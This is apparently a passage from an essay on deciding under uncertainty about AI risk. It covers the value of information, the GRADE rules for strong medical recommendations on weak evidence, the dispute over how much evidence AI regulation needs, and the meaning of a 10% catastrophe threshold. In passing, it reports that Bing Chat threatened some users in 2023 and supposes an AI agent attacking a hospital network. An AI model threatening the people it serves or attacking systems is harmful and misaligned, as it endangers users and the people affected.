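"Investigate" is good advice only if what someone learns could change what they do. Suppose the editor's company publishes AI-written articles and worries that a false one will lead to a lawsuit. Extra checks would cost $10,000 over five years and prevent a loss of $200,000. She thinks the chance of a lawsuit in that time is either 2% or 12%, and has no reason to favor either figure.

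The checks cost $10,000 and would prevent a $200,000 loss, so they pay for themselves if the chance of that loss is above 5%. At 2%, they prevent an average loss of $4,000, leaving the company $6,000 worse off on average. At 12%, they prevent an average loss of $24,000, for an average net gain of $14,000.

| Plan | If the chance is 2% | If the chance is 12% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
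| Start the checks now | −$6,000 | $14,000 | $4,000 |
| Learn the true chance, then decide | $0 | $14,000 | $7,000 |

Learning the true chance raises the average from $4,000 to $7,000, so the company should pay up to $3,000 for a study that reveals it. Economists call this amount the value of information. All of it comes from the case where the chance is 2% and the study stops the company from buying checks it doesn't need. If the two possible figures were 6% and 12%, the study would be worth nothing, because the checks would pay for themselves either way.

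Real studies can also be wrong. A study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth $1,000, but one that was right 70% of the time would be worth nothing. Even if the less accurate study reported 2%, the chance that the true figure was 12% would still be high enough for the checks to break even on average, so she would have no reason to change her plan.

Waiting for a study reduces its value further. If the danger is spread evenly over the five years and the checks cost $10,000 whenever they begin, a one-year wait lowers the value of a perfect study from $3,000 to $600. A two-year wait leaves the company $1,800 worse off than if it had started the checks at once.

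She does better if she can stop the checks partway through. If they cost $2,000 a year, she can start them now, run the one-year study alongside, and cancel them if the answer is 2%. Her average gain is then $6,400, more than she would get by starting the checks without a study or by waiting for the study before starting them. That is why the grid pairs investigation with cheap, reversible precautions.

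Averages understate the case for acting early against a loss the company couldn't survive. The harm from delay also depends on how fast the technology moves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that many preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines for human-level AI, and it recommends putting quick ones first. It also says that waiting for experts to agree isn't viable, since they may go on disagreeing until events settle the question.

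### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Health panels have had to decide how firmly to recommend a treatment when nobody is sure that it works. Under GRADE, the system for rating evidence on treatments, they make a strong recommendation when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, or the reverse, and a weak or "conditional" one when the balance is less clear. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances.

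*GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) identifies five such circumstances. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

| What the panel knows | Example | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment might save people whose lives are in danger | An antiviral drug for bird flu | For the treatment |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or high cost is not | Whole-body scans to look for cancer | Against the scans |
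| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer | Clearing a stomach infection with drugs, instead of radiotherapy or surgery, for an early lymphoma | For the safer option |
| Two options work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Against the drugs that may cause harm |
| A treatment has modest benefits but might cause catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against the treatment |

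Cost matters as well. The panel that recommended the antiviral reasoned that treating sporadic cases was not expensive, but that argument would not have justified giving the drug to a whole population. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, includes a table supplied by Guyatt that lists the values and costs assumed for each exception. For the bird flu drug, the panel had to place a very high value on an uncertain chance of saving lives, and the extra cost had to be small relative to the benefit.

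The first and last exceptions look most useful for AI, but neither carries over easily. In the first, the patient is already in danger and only the remedy is in doubt. This exception fits the case of an AI agent attacking a hospital's network right now. It fits much less well when the danger itself is uncertain, as with most catastrophic AI risks.

The last exception recommends withholding a treatment that might cause a catastrophe. Whether that supports caution about AI depends on what counts as the treatment. If a company is about to release a model with modest benefits that might help someone make a biological weapon, the release is the treatment, and the exception supports holding it back. But if a legislature is considering a ban on such models, the ban is also a treatment. Opponents could invoke the second exception, because the ban would have certain drawbacks and uncertain benefits.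 Using GRADE wouldn't settle that argument, but both sides would have to say which action they are judging and what they would regret.

Exceptions also tend to become common. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined eight Irish national guidelines and found 151 strong recommendations, 96 of which had evidence of low or very low certainty, or no studies at all. None of the guidelines cited any of the five exceptions. The researchers could afterward match most of the 78 recommendations that had at least some evidence to an exception, usually the one for life-threatening situations. This is less surprising because half the guidelines dealt with emergencies. None matched the exception for catastrophic harm, so these guidelines contain no example of the exception that AI policy would need most.

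*Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* lists further reasons that public health panels give, including that people already use a measure widely without known harm, though that reason is sound only if someone has looked for harm.

Hormone replacement therapy shows what can go wrong when doctors read recommendations as stronger than the evidence behind them. In the 1990s, weak evidence from observational studies suggested that the therapy protected women from heart disease after menopause, and equally weak evidence suggested that it raised the risk of breast cancer. Doctors took panels' recommendations as strong, and many encouraged their patients to start treatment. Randomized trials later confirmed the cancer risk but found no protection against heart disease, at least for women well past menopause. Andrews and colleagues conclude that a weak recommendation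 would have been right, perhaps even one against the treatment.

### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Governments face the same problem with less evidence and no agreed rules. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Many people want better evidence before governments act on AI risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate against. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, would keep existing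 rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a more limited position in a 2024 article, calling for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy.

Casper and colleagues, who quote all four, answer that high standards favor inaction because the available evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Gradual effects on society are harder to study than a model's test scores, and there is no data on unprecedented disasters. Industry also pays for much of the research. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. *Honest Brokers in AI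 Regulation* (2026), a study of what evidence reaches US regulators through public comments, describes a related danger called information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions by supplying large volumes of technical material.

Casper and colleagues also show that some recent statements about AI closely resemble past defenses of tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The argument is weaker than it looks because Casper and colleagues picked debates in which the danger turned out to be real. Waiting for such evidence would have been good advice about hormone therapy in the 1990s. A fair test would also include feared harms that never occurred.

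Their better argument depends on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks.

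These researchers disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani's group also wanted incident reporting and monitoring, although according to Casper and colleagues it didn't say what regulators should do to achieve them. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper were all in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that generate evidence, such as safety evaluations and incident reporting.

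The remaining disagreement is partly about cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, which seems right. An independent risk assessment is a much bigger burden, and they give no figures for it. They note that the largest developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments, but the requirement would still burden a small company that has made no such promise. Some of the 15 measures are clearly cheap precautions, while others need the same cost comparison as any other mitigation.

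Timing is a harder problem, because process rules help only if the evidence arrives before the harm. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties openly, and revising controls as results come in. That works best if a government can revise quickly, but major legislation typically takes years, while AI systems improve from month to month. One remedy is to agree on the response in advance. Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer promises specific safeguards if a test shows that a model has a particular dangerous ability. People who disagree about whether a danger exists may still agree on what result would show it. A legislature could write similar commitments into law, and give precautionary rules an expiry date so that ineffective ones don't become permanent.

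### Whether a 10% chance of catastrophe is intolerable

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that the 10% chance of catastrophe it calls "intolerable" would probably trigger mandatory mitigation under many risk-governance frameworks. The paper cites two sources for this, both about dams in the United States. One is the Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines, and the other explains the Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines. The paper's conclusion changes "many" frameworks to "most" without citing any further sources.

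The comparison with dams doesn't fit several of the risks well. A dam has an owner who can inspect it, repair it or lower the water, but nobody owns competitive dynamics, so it isn't obvious who would have to comply with a mandatory requirement.

The bigger difficulty is that the survey's thresholds of a million deaths and $100 billion in losses lead to very different conclusions if the panel was too pessimistic. Suppose a risk rated at 10% really had a 0.1% chance. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths still averages 1,000 deaths over five years, which a government could reasonably find intolerable, especially if a cheap measure would prevent most of them. A 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion averages $100 million over the same period across the whole world, which is unremarkable.

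So the inference is fairly robust for risks that could kill huge numbers of people, but fragile where panelists were thinking mainly about money. The published averages don't separate these cases.

Calling a risk "intolerable" also doesn't determine which policy to adopt. Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations, so anyone who took 10% as a firm limit would have to demand stronger measures for all five, including environmental harm. The survey has no information on what those measures would achieve or cost.

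Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that organizations should set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyze any risks. The Delphi study, which Ziosi co-wrote, used 10% only as a reference level, not as such a criterion. A regulator who wanted a usable answer could set one limit for deaths and another for financial losses, then ask a new panel for the probability of exceeding each.
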